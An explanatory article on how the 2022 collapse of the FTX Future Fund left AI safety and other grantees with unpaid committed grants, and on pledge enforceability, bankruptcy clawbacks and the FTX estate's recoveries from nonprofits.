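# Single-funder dependence and runway planning after the 2022 FTX Future Fund collapse

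## The FTX Future Fund and how its grants stopped

Single-funder dependence means that losing one funder would force an organization to close or cut its core work. How long the organization could then last depends on its runway, the number of months it can operate on the money it can count on. Nonprofits of every kind face this problem. It became acute in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, in November 2022. That month the FTX Future Fund, a very large donor less than nine months old, stopped paying grants it had promised.

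### The donor and the plan

FTX, based in the Bahamas, was a cryptocurrency exchange, a company where customers deposited money to trade digital currencies. At its height it was the second largest in the world. Sam Bankman-Fried started it in 2019, two years after co-founding a trading firm, Alameda Research. He often told journalists that he had gone into finance only to give the proceeds away (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*). Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out which uses of money do the most good, call this "earning to give". Estimates of his fortune at one point exceeded $22 billion.

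The movement's reasoning leads many of its members to work on preventing rare catastrophes that could affect everyone, especially pandemics and uncontrolled AI. Two of the richest donors close to it, Bankman-Fried and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, therefore funded much the same work. Moskovitz gave through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. An AI safety group that wanted a large grant in 2022 had few funders to apply to besides these two.

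The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and its staff thought they could in principle deploy $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The money was for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, in fields such as AI, biological risks, economic growth and relations between the great powers. Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, ran the Fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined them by June.

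Most of the Fund's money came from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All four were executives of FTX or Alameda, so their wealth came from the same source.

### Three ways of giving

Beckstead's team treated 2022 as a year for testing ways to give money away quickly and at scale. Their favorite experiment was regranting, in which the Fund gave people budgets from which to recommend grants on its behalf. The Fund started with about 20 of these regrantors in February and had more than 100 by early April. It set aside over $100 million for a trial of roughly six months, with individual budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars.

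For each regrant, a regrantor found a person or project and sent the Fund a recommendation. The Fund's staff screened it, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically approved it within 72 hours. The Fund, not the regrantor, then paid the recipient. Funders later argued over whether this was a good way to make grants, but it was fast. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended a grant for Leach to work on biosecurity policy full time. The staff approved it within 24 hours, soon enough for Leach to take it instead of a pending offer from a law firm.

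The second method was an open call, which ran for three weeks from 28 February. The Fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, about 4%. The staff decided most cases within about two weeks. The remaining grants were staff-led, meaning that Beckstead's team funded projects it knew of and thought were good. These grants were few and large. They included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants of its own, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups.

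By mid-June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million together. Its first public update gave these figures:

| Way of giving | Number | Amount | For AI | Under $50,000 | $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 ($11M) | 110 ($2M) | 11 ($23M) |
| Open call | 69 | about $27M | 15 ($5M) | 6 (under $1M) | 14 ($15M) |
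| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 ($5M) | 3 (under $1M) | 16 ($71M) |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 ($20M) | 119 ($2M) | 41 ($109M) |

(The Fund rounded its amounts, so the columns do not all add up exactly.)

The largest AI safety regrant the Fund highlighted was $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit that was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million through the open call for work on alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The ML Safety Scholars Program was to get up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks in the summer. AI Impacts, a small research group, was to get up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Smaller awards went to individual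 researchers, including $37,500 to Thomas Kwa and $42,600 to Andi Peng. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 were for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mostly in AI safety.

### Who was exposed

By dollar value, the Fund's collapse mostly affected recipients of large grants. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more totaled $109 million, or 83% of the money. The 119 grants under $50,000 made up 45% of all grants but totaled only about $2 million, an average of $17,000 each.

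Large and small grantees were exposed in different ways. The Centre for Effective Altruism stood to lose millions, but its British charity reported £23 million in assets in mid-2021. Kahn found that it had already named the "loss of major donors" as a significant risk in its filings with the charity regulator. A researcher whose salary was a $20,000 grant had no organizational assets to fall back on. But the small grants were cheap to replace. Another donor could have covered all of them in full with $2 million, while hardly anyone could have replaced the 41 large ones.

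AI safety grants tended to be small. They made up 29% of the Fund's grants but only 15% of its money, and regrantors made 60 of the 76. The Fund published size ranges for each way of giving, not for each cause, so the typical size of an AI safety grant has to be inferred. About two thirds of all regrants were under $50,000, and if Ought's $5 million counts as AI safety, which it very likely does, the other 59 AI safety regrants averaged about $100,000. Most of the AI safety recipients were probably individuals or very small teams.

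The regranting rules made these regrants more fragile than their sizes alone suggest. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), which set out the rules, warned that staff were less likely to approve money for organizations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things. It asked regrantors to start new projects and bring in new people. This is a sensible way to find work that other donors have missed, but it also selects for recipients who have exactly one funder. Part of regrantors' pay depended on whether the staff later funded their projects directly, which gave them another reason to look for projects the Fund might keep supporting. A small first regrant could therefore look like a step toward a bigger grant, and counts of promised grants don't include that expected income.

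Size is still only a rough guide to exposure. The June figures count grants, not people, and include some investments in companies. They omit the share of each recipient's income that came from the Fund and the amount it had received by November, the two numbers that mattered most for working out how long its money would last.

### From a news story to bankruptcy, 2 to 11 November 2022

The first public sign of trouble was a CoinDesk report on 2 November about Alameda's balance sheet. According to CoinDesk's *The Epic Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Exchange* (2022), the trading firm had invested heavily in FTT, a token that FTX had created. Holders of FTT got discounts on FTX's trading fees but could not easily turn a large amount of it into cash. If Alameda's wealth was mostly FTT, both Alameda and the exchange that Bankman-Fried ran alongside it were in danger.

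On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell all its FTT, which was worth about $580 million according to 6abc's *A timeline of the historic collapse of FTX*. Other holders sold too, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX did not have the money to pay them. On 8 November Bankman-Fried told employees that the exchange had effectively paused withdrawals, according to The Block's *FTX collapse timeline*. Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX that same day, but withdrew from the deal a day later after looking at FTX's books.

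On 10 November Bankman-Fried announced that Alameda was winding down, and a Bahamian regulator froze FTX assets. The Future Fund's staff resigned that day. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday the 11th, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported early that morning that it had happened on Thursday. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than 100 affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware.

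Grantees who followed the cryptocurrency press closely had eight days of warning, and others had perhaps two. The regranting trial was due to run until about October, so some recipients may have heard of their grants only weeks before the collapse.

In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor." A committed grant is one that a funder has approved and told the recipient about, whether or not the funder has paid any of it. The five also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the money. They apologized, gave grantees an email address, and offered to answer questions as best they could in a personal capacity.

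The departing staff did not say which grants would go unpaid, and they probably could not have known. They also did not address whether a recipient could legally hold the Fund to its promise. After they left, grantees had no one to deal with who could act for the Fund. Regrantors could not take on that role because they were never employees, had no authority to speak for the Fund and had never held the money.

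The Future Fund seems to have relied, at least in part, on money directly from Bankman-Fried's companies, which may explain how trouble at the exchange could stop the charity in two days. A foundation with its own endowment can keep paying grants for years after its founder's business fails. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* reports that a pandemic-preparedness group called 1Day Sooner got a $25,000 grant in May 2022 by wire from North Dimension Inc., one of the firms that later appeared in the bankruptcy filing. A person familiar with the Fund told Bloomberg that millions of dollars had come from a bankrupt FTX subsidiary in this way, which raised the fear that recipients might have to give money back.

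The collapse also affected Bankman-Fried's other charities. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, had a $5 million grant from his family foundation, Building a Stronger Future. It received the first instalment in February 2022, but in November the foundation put on hold the other two, due in April 2023 and April 2024.

In 2023 a jury found that Bankman-Fried had defrauded FTX's customers and investors of billions of dollars. According to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026), customers, investors and lenders were left more than $11 billion short, and in June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction for which he was sentenced to 25 years in prison.

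### How much was outstanding

In November 2022, nobody outside the Fund could say how much it still owed. The last public total, $160 million as of 1 September, counted commitments rather than payments, as Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropic Fallout from the Collapse of FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) pointed out. The list behind that total missed recent grants, because the staff updated it only quarterly, and included offers that recipients had turned down. Our World in Data, a nonprofit that publishes statistics on global problems, had declined $7.5 million after due diligence checks. The research organization MITRE had declined $485,000 for work on bioweapons and asked the Fund to remove the grant from its website.

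*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count that the Fund had earmarked about $30 million for AI safety. The figure had been $20 million in June. The count also includes $500 million that went from FTX to the AI company Anthropic, separate from the Fund's grants.

The best available figure for promised money that was never paid, across all causes, is about $90 million, from a single unnamed source cited by Bloomberg. That would be more than half of the September total, but the true share was probably somewhat lower because the staff had approved more grants by November than the public list included.

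## What a committed grant is, and what grantees built on it

In November 2022, one Future Fund grantee might have received the whole grant and spent half of it, while another had only an email promising the money. Both had committed grants. The disbursed part of a grant is the money that has reached the recipient's bank account. Funders often pay in instalments, called tranches, so a grant can stay partly disbursed for years.

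| Stage | What the recipient has | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | A hint from a regrantor or staff member that the application looks good | The funder can say no and owes nothing |
| Approval | The funder's decision, usually in an email | The funder can fail or withdraw before anyone signs |
| Signed agreement | Written terms on amount, purpose and payment dates | The funder can run out of money, or the recipient can miss a condition |
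| Paid tranche | Cash | Later tranches may never come, and someone may demand this one back |
| Money spent | Staff, rent, finished work | Any repayment has to come out of other income |

The Future Fund took people through the first two stages very fast. Payment could take much longer, and people made plans in between.

### When a promise counts as income

Under American accounting rules, a nonprofit can count a grant as income long before any money arrives, provided the promise is unconditional or its conditions have been met. In KPMG's (2018) decision chart, a promise is conditional if the recipient must overcome a barrier and the donor can take back or withhold the money if the recipient fails. PwC's *Conditions on contributions* gives the example of a foundation that promises an opera company $100,000 if the company raises another $100,000 by the end of its financial year. The company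 records the foundation's $100,000 as revenue once it has raised the matching money, even if the foundation has not yet paid.

Under the older rules, a nonprofit could count a conditional promise at once if it had only a remote chance of missing the condition. Since a 2018 revision, it has to wait until it meets the condition, however likely that is, as Clark Schaefer Hackett's *Improved Guidance for Not-for-Profit Grant and Contribution Accounting* explains. A promise with unclear terms counts as conditional, according to ASAE's *How New Guidance Affects Accounting for Contributions and Grants*, and money that arrives before the nonprofit has met the condition is a liability. These rules could have mattered for "up to" grants, like those to AI Impacts and the ML Safety Scholars Program, if the agreements let the Fund withhold part of the money.

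Restricting a grant's purpose or timing does not make it conditional. If ProPublica's $5 million grant had no barrier in its terms, the newsroom would have counted all of it as income when the donor made the promise, even though two of the three instalments were still a year or more away. Such accounts are correct but a poor guide to how much cash an organization has.

The test for conditions also doesn't cover whether the donor can pay. Accountants handle that separately, by reducing the recorded value of promises they no longer expect to collect. They would have had no obvious reason to do this for the Future Fund's promises until the week of the collapse.

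### When a charitable promise binds

American courts enforce many pledges to charities, even though a contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises the other something of value, and donors usually get little or nothing in return. Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Contributions* describes a case in which a New Jersey appeals court said that the great majority of states treat a charitable pledge as an enforceable contract. Courts tend to justify enforcement by finding some consideration or by finding that the charity relied on the promise.

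The usual reliance rule comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, which the bankruptcy judge James Marlar quoted in a *Memorandum Decision* (2011). A promise binds without consideration if three things hold:

- The person making it should have expected the recipient to act on it.
- The recipient did act on it.
- Enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice.

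Another clause removes the need to prove reliance for charitable pledges, but few states have adopted it. As of 2005, only Iowa and New Jersey appeared to have done so, according to Frederick Martone, the judge who heard the appeal from Marlar's decision, in *St. Joseph's Foundation and Barrow Neurological Foundation v. Bashas' Incorporated et al* (2012).

Whether a charity can enforce a pledge therefore depends heavily on what it did because of the promise. Morton Shoe, which went bankrupt in Massachusetts, had given $10,000 a year to Combined Jewish Philanthropies of Greater Boston from 1976 to 1978. It pledged the same amount for each of the next two years but never paid. The charity set its budget and hired staff after each pledge drive, and borrowed from banks to pay its beneficiaries before the pledged money arrived. In *In Re Morton Shoe Co., Inc* (1984), Judge James Gabriel found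 both consideration and reliance, and allowed the charity's claim for the full $20,000.

Bashas', an Arizona grocery company, had promised two hospital foundations $25,000 a year for ten years and paid $40,000 before its bankruptcy in 2009. The foundations claimed $145,000 of the rest and got nothing. They said they had relied on the pledge to build a new tower, but the tower had opened in 2006 with only a fraction of the money in hand. Martone pointed out that the pledge had not led them to sign any binding contracts and that losing it did not threaten their existence. He called it "greedy" to insist on a gift at the expense of suppliers who had provided goods and services.

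Two months later, the Alabama Supreme Court reached the opposite result and enforced a pledge the donor had never signed. According to Nonprofit Issues' *Unsigned Gift Pledge Enforceable Against Donor's Estate*, a synagogue had used the pledge to encourage other donors, and that was enough to show it had relied on the pledge. In that case, though, the donor had died and his estate could pay.

A charity that hires people because of a pledge therefore has a stronger legal claim than one that waits for the money before hiring, though the charity that waits also has less need of a claim.

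If a donor goes bankrupt, even a binding pledge gives the charity only an unsecured claim, meaning one with no collateral behind it. Creditors with better claims are paid first, and the charity shares whatever remains with everyone else in the same position. If there is enough for 30 cents on the dollar, a $100,000 pledge becomes $30,000, probably paid years later, which is too late to help an organization with three months of cash.

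Claims for work already done have a better chance of succeeding. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's charitable giving, wanted $650,000 of his unpaid bonus to go to the pandemic-preparedness group 1Day Sooner. Judge Karen Owens allowed it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). The nonprofit would get the money through an employee's claim for pay, without anyone having to enforce a promised grant. But the trust that recovers money for FTX's creditors appealed two days later (Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026).

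### Who had made the promise

The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation. The legal entity behind its grants seems to have been FTX Foundation, Inc., a nonprofit corporation that changed its name to FTX Philanthropy in the second half of 2022. Bankman-Fried was its sole member, and its directors included Ellison, Singh and Wang, executives whose money the Fund was giving away.

The clearest description of how the money moved is in the *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, which Judge Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware issued in February 2026. The FTX Recovery Trust had sued Goodly Labs, a nonprofit focused on AI, over $500,000 it received in March 2022 and $185,000 it received on 17 October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. According to the trust, each sum passed from the companies through FTX Philanthropy to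 Goodly in a single day. The trust also alleges that FTX Philanthropy was funded mainly with Alameda money mixed with customer deposits, although Bankman-Fried had publicly promised it at least 1% of FTX's fees. Owens had to accept these allegations as true at this stage, so they are not findings.

They do fit with other evidence. FTX Trading's *Complaint* (2023) against Bankman-Fried's parents quotes emails from his father, Joseph Bankman, who chose some of the group's charitable gifts. Bankman told the foundation's chief executive that they would fund such gifts "from FTX or Alameda". In July 2022 he asked for a $50,000 donation from the foundation, adding that FTX's American exchange could send it if that was easier. These were not Future Fund grants, but nobody seems to have cared much which account a gift came from. An earlier lawsuit, covered by Fortune (2023), alleges that the foundation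 got money directly from accounts that held customers' funds.

FTX Philanthropy did not file for bankruptcy. An unpaid grantee with a signed agreement had a claim against the charity, which had stopped operating and probably had little money of its own. To share in what the bankrupt companies had left, the grantee would have had to argue that the charity and the companies were really one enterprise. The trust is making that argument against Goodly to get grants back, and Owens has let it go ahead. An unpaid grantee could try it too, but would be asking the court to leave defrauded customers with less so that a gift could go through. The Bashas' rulings suggest that many judges would refuse.

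There was no endowment either. Bankman-Fried told *The New York Times* that his giving was "pay-as-we-go" because he was "not liquid enough for it to make sense to do an endowment". The founder of CEEALAR, a charity that houses people who work on effective altruist projects, quoted that remark a few days after the collapse in *Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag?* (2022), and argued that Bankman-Fried should have given shares or cryptocurrency to a foundation that outsiders controlled, which should then have sold them for cash. A professional investor commented on the essay that such sales of private shares were easy to arrange in 2020 and 2021.

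Other commenters replied that the Future Fund did not stop for lack of cash. Its staff could not legally or morally hand out money that might have come from fraud, and a court would probably have frozen an endowment too. This reply fits what happened in November 2022, and it means an endowment protects grantees less than it seems to if the donor turns out to be a criminal. But a crypto fortune can also disappear without fraud. If prices had collapsed, or hackers had emptied a solvent exchange, an independent foundation would have kept paying grants from money it already held.

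### What grantees had done with the money

No public count appears to exist of the people and organizations that lost promised money. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, went through the Fund's deleted website and found at least 20 researchers at top universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. Grants to university projects totaled more than $13 million. These figures come from announcements, so they don't show which grants were paid. A student grantee told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. That seems high, since the Fund had made only 119 grants under $50,000 to recipients of any kind by mid-June, though it made more afterwards.

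The Fund approved Korbinian Kettnaker's grant, for example, but never paid it. The $158,000 was for a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, which began in October 2022 and was due to take four years. Tuition was about £27,000 a year and living costs £18,000, so the grant would have covered roughly three of the four years. The money had not arrived by November, but Kettnaker expected it in time for the first end-of-term bill. After the collapse, the college gave Kettnaker until 31 January to find other funding. Kettnaker found none, asked to put the place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

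Kettnaker had started a course because a grant had been approved, and the law student Braden Leach had turned down a law firm's offer. Counts of unpaid grants don't include the options people turned down, and those decisions are hard to reverse when the money stops.

ProPublica had also relied on a promised grant, though from a different Bankman-Fried foundation, to put together a team to report on the origins of COVID-19, bioterrorism and preparation for future pandemics. When the later payments were in doubt, its leaders told staff that they would pay for the work from other resources, Kahn reported. Kettnaker had no other resources, and so lost the place within three months.

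A record of regular payment could also mislead. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, was closely tied to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*, court filings list a $2 million grant to CFAR in March 2022 and another 14 transfers, worth $2.9 million, by October. Fifteen payments in eight months gave good reason to expect another. FTX also approved $1.5 million for Lightcone that October, but it is unclear whether it ever paid that money.

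The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, had a much easier time. It had received $1.25 million earlier in 2022 and still had most of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that it would set the money aside for FTX's customers and creditors, and it later returned the grant, less expenses. ARC called this a "particularly straightforward decision" because other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for groups that were less likely to raise more money and had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started. Such groups also had less reason to publish a statement, so public statements probably understate the damage.

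Some grantmakers may have promised grants out of money that they had only been promised themselves. If a grantmaker like Longview Philanthropy promises a grant out of FTX money it hasn't yet received, the recipient can lose the grant without having dealt with FTX. The Boston charity in the Morton Shoe case borrowed to pay its beneficiaries immediately and bore the risk of unpaid pledges itself. An intermediary can do that only if a bank will lend to it and no single pledge is so large that losing it would bankrupt the intermediary.

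### Whether relying on the promise was a mistake

*Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag?* argues against relying on such promises because pledges "don't count for much" until the money is secure. One commenter wanted reports of a donor's pledges to show how much the donor had paid, and thought that large funders should get no credit for a pledge until they had paid it. On this view, grantees and their advisers made an ordinary mistake about risk. The Fund was less than a year old, and its money came from a few executives of one group of companies in a volatile industry, so people could see that the money might not be there in two years without suspecting a crime.

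The usual defense is that new organizations have no choice and that the fraud was hidden. A founder can't recruit anyone without a salary to offer, and funders rarely pay several years of salary in advance. The fraud also fooled people with far more at stake and far better access. In January 2022, FTX's main company was reportedly valued at $32 billion. One commenter under Beckstead and colleagues' resignation letter argued that a charity has no moral duty to check a donor closely enough to uncover fraud, because no society could function if everyone investigated everyone they dealt with. The commenter mentioned that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had accepted matching funds from Google, which surely makes some of its money from criminals who use its services.

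Another commenter answered that the duty to check a funder grows with dependence. It is small when the funder is one of hundreds of customers, larger when it is one of four big donors, and larger still when it is somebody's only source of income for two years. This seems right, but the most dependent recipients were often the least able to investigate. Our World in Data had trustees who could run checks and turn the money down, while a student with one grant did not.

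Some people had private warnings. A member of Lightcone's team wrote in the same thread that he had told many colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, although nobody he had talked to expected large-scale fraud. Lightcone took the Future Fund's money anyway. He thought this left more for others at Open Philanthropy and similar funders, and that FTX money would come with more freedom. But when Lightcone needed a loan to buy property, he encouraged it to use a different lender, because a long-term relationship with FTX worried him more than accepting a grant.

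Most critics accept that grantees could not have detected the fraud, but they reject the idea that only fraud could have made the promise unsafe. Defenders argue that grantees had no realistic alternative. They are right that charities commonly hire on promised money, as the one in Boston did, and the legal test of whether a donor should have expected a charity to act on a pledge reflects that practice. But the Boston charity, which lost $20,000 when Morton Shoe failed, was relying on many pledges at once, while a Future Fund grantee with no other income was relying on one.

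The critics therefore have the better argument about how safe the money was, but that doesn't make each grantee's decision a bad one. Bankman-Fried's remark about having no endowment seems to have been published only after the collapse, so grantees could not have acted on it. They could have asked when the first payment would arrive and put off anything hard to reverse until it did. For an organization hiring its second employee, that might have meant a delay of a few weeks. But Kettnaker's course started in October whether or not the money had come, so waiting could have meant losing a year.

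## Clawbacks: when money already received can be reclaimed

Grantees who had received their money by November 2022 were better off than Kettnaker, but they could still lose it. When a company goes bankrupt, its assets and legal claims form a bankruptcy estate, which managers and lawyers run for the people the company owes. A clawback is a demand or lawsuit by the estate to recover money the company paid out before the bankruptcy. It can cover a whole grant, including any money already spent on salaries and rent.

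### Preferences and fraudulent transfers

American law gives an estate two main grounds for taking money back. One is a preference claim, under section 547 of the Bankruptcy Code, which is meant to keep things fair among creditors. Suppose a failing company owes ten suppliers $100,000 each and pays one of them in full a week before it files for bankruptcy. The other nine must share what is left. The estate can reclaim the payment if the company was insolvent when it paid, the payment was for an existing debt, and the supplier received more than it would have in a liquidation. This normally covers only payments made in the 90 days before the filing, a period that for FTX began in mid-August 2022.

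A fraudulent transfer claim under section 548 reaches payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, which includes every payment the Future Fund made. The estate can use such a claim to undo a gift from an insolvent company even if everyone involved meant well. Lawyers call this constructive fraud.

| Claim | How far back | What the estate has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 90 days | An insolvent company paid an existing debt, and that creditor did better than it would have in a liquidation |
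| Constructive fraudulent transfer | 2 years | An insolvent company got much less than it gave |
| Actual fraudulent transfer | 2 years | The company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors |

A recipient can lose on any of these even if it did nothing wrong and knew of no wrongdoing. Estates can also sue under state law, which typically covers transfers made within about the past four years.

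An ordinary grant fits the definition of a constructive fraudulent transfer almost perfectly. The donor gets nothing its creditors could sell, so the bankruptcy estate mainly has to prove that the donor was insolvent when it paid.

In February 2026, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware rejected Goodly Labs' argument that it is hard to see how a donation to an AI nonprofit could be meant to defraud anyone. Goodly Labs had made the argument against a suit by the FTX Recovery Trust, which took over the estate's lawsuits. Judge Owens reasoned that the donations improved the public image of Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, which helped to hide the fraud and attract investors. New investment helped the business grow, and Bankman-Fried allegedly planned to use that growth to replace the missing customer money. If this reasoning survives a trial, it could apply to nearly any donation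 that FTX made.

### Why the usual defenses were weak

A recipient can keep a transfer to the extent that it gave value in exchange and acted in good faith. Goodly and similar recipients could easily show good faith, but charities have more trouble showing that they gave value. Research on AI alignment, for example, may be worth a great deal to the world without returning any money to the company that paid for it.

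Some defenders of the grantees suggested that FTX had received value in the form of a better reputation. That argument might have worked for a solvent company with an honest business. In FTX's case it looks dangerous, because Owens relied on that same reputational benefit to connect the donations with the fraud.

The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 shields cash gifts to charity from constructive fraud claims if they total no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or if they exceed that but fit the donor's usual practice. The donor has to be a "natural person", so gifts from FTX's companies don't qualify. The law also doesn't protect gifts made with actual intent to defraud creditors.

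Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks that extending the 1998 law to gifts from companies and foundations would have been a substantial improvement. He also says that several judges have called for more protection for nonprofits while ruling against them. A commenter who debated him doubted that any workable reform would have helped Lightcone. The commenter argued that Congress would have to choose a limit that made sense for both grocery stores and technology firms, and that a much shorter look-back period would encourage failing businesses to give their money away before creditors could get it. The commenter seems right about FTX, since extending the law to companies would still have left grantees open to the actual fraud claim. It would help grantees of companies that fail without fraud, which is probably the more common case.

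Charities that got FTX money through another organization have a further defense under section 550. The estate can recover money from later recipients, but not from one who took it in good faith, for value, and without knowing that the original transfer could be undone. Courts have often allowed that value to go to the intermediary instead of the bankrupt company. A researcher who did contracted work for an intermediary might therefore be safe even if the intermediary was not, but a charity that received a gift from it would have a harder time showing that it gave value.

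Although the Future Fund called some of its grants "regrants", it paid them itself, so their recipients were no further down the chain than its other grantees. Whether any grantees counted as later recipients depended on FTX Philanthropy, the nonprofit through which the money passed. If it was truly separate from the bankrupt companies, it was the first recipient and all the Fund's grantees were later recipients. If it was just another part of FTX, as the trust argues against Goodly, the grantees were the first recipients and lose the defense available to later ones.

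### Whether a binding promise makes things worse

A signed grant agreement can leave a grantee more exposed to a preference claim than a friendly email would. A preference has to be payment of a debt, and a pure gift doesn't pay one. If the promise was legally binding, a payment in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing could be a preference.

A binding promise helps a charity keep payments made outside those 90 days, because paying off a debt counts as value. Suppose a healthy company makes a binding five-year pledge, becomes insolvent in the third year, and pays the fourth instalment six months before filing for bankruptcy. The estate would have trouble recovering that instalment, but it could probably recover a voluntary gift made on the same day. Inside the 90 days, a charity that has received regular instalments can still argue that the payment was made in the ordinary course of business.

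Repaying money can also give the recipient a new claim against the estate. A supplier who returns a preference becomes a creditor again and shares in whatever the other creditors get. A charity that repays an instalment of a binding pledge might be treated the same way. A charity that repays a simple gift would probably get nothing, because it gave the company nothing in return.

In FTX's case this could have mattered a lot, because the estate's plan forecast paying general creditors more than in full. In 2024 an anonymous representative of one nonprofit argued that charities were giving up too easily, because a charity with a valid claim would return its grant and then get it all back, which would benefit only the lawyers. Others replied that an insolvent company shouldn't have been making donations, so its grantees had no claim. The reply seems right for most grants, but the representative's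 argument could still help a charity negotiate. A charity had to raise it before settling, since signing would probably forfeit any such claim.

A more binding promise makes a payment shortly before bankruptcy easier to reclaim as a preference, but that is a poor reason to avoid one. For Future Fund grantees, a more binding promise probably made little difference. The Fund made its promises when FTX was allegedly already insolvent, and an estate can undo a promise given for nothing in return, just as it can undo a payment. Any debt was also owed by FTX Philanthropy, which never went bankrupt. This may be why the suit against Goodly includes no preference claim, even though one of the two payments fell within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing.

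### What grantees heard, and what they did with their money

A few days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, Molly Kovite, published legal background for worried FTX grantees. She warned that anyone who had received money from a bankrupt FTX company since about 11 August would probably be asked to return some or all of it. Claims on earlier payments were less common and harder to prove, and tended to involve large or irregular transfers. She advised people to expect years of tedious legal proceedings, and to use the wait to calm down before making big decisions.

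An explainer from outside lawyers added that innocent recipients could lose and that claims could extend to subgrantees and contractors. It said people outside the United States could be sued in an American court, but that collecting from them might require going to court again in their own country, which would only be worth the trouble for larger sums.

This advice was careful given how little anyone knew, but its emphasis on the last 90 days turned out to be misleading. Effective Ventures, the largest known charitable case, had to repay everything it received in 2022, and the Goodly suit treats a payment from March the same way as one from October. Other lawyers had reportedly thought it very unlikely that preference claims would apply to Future Fund grantees at all. A grantee paid in April could easily have read the early warnings and felt too safe.

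People at FTX-funded AI groups told reporters anonymously that they feared clawbacks, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. A widely discussed Effective Altruism Forum post urged grantees to stop spending Future Fund money, if possible, until the law was clearer. ARC set its grant aside. Another recipient, a freelance researcher called Elizabeth, stopped her project as soon as she heard FTX was in trouble.

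Freezing the money was much harder for organizations with employees. Suppose a group had received $300,000, had spent $200,000 of it, and was spending $25,000 a month. The remaining $100,000 would last four months. If the group froze that money, it would have no runway and could still owe the $200,000 it had spent. If it kept spending, it might later have to repay $300,000 with an empty bank account. Fear of clawbacks could therefore stop work even at organizations that never received a letter.

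### What the estate recovered

The bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX. According to the examiner's May 2024 report, the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They worked down from the largest, passing smaller ones to a second law firm, and decided that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. By the time of the report, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone.

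Over a third of the $70 million probably came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the career advice service 80,000 Hours, and several other projects. Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the examiner's total includes this payment, the other nonprofits returned less than $1 million each on average.

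The American charity paid about $22.5 million of that. In return, the estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million paid in 2018 and 2019, according to a discussion Habryka started when the settlement became public. One participant thought the charity had no good defense for keeping the 2022 money but a much stronger case for the 2018 money. The 2018 payments were made more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it is less clear that Alameda was insolvent then. The British charity paid the remaining $4.2 million.

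Most of the American money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. Effective Ventures assured donors that none of its projects would have to find extra money for the settlement. It had paid with FTX money it still held and other funds whose original donors had agreed to that use.

Because all these projects belonged to the same legal entities, a claim over one project's grant threatened the others. When Effective Ventures announced the settlement, it said it would turn its projects into independent organizations over the next year or two, partly because the events of 2022 had made the downsides of centralization clearer. Sharing a legal entity spares a young project from handling its own payroll and compliance, but also exposes it to claims over money that donors gave to the other projects.

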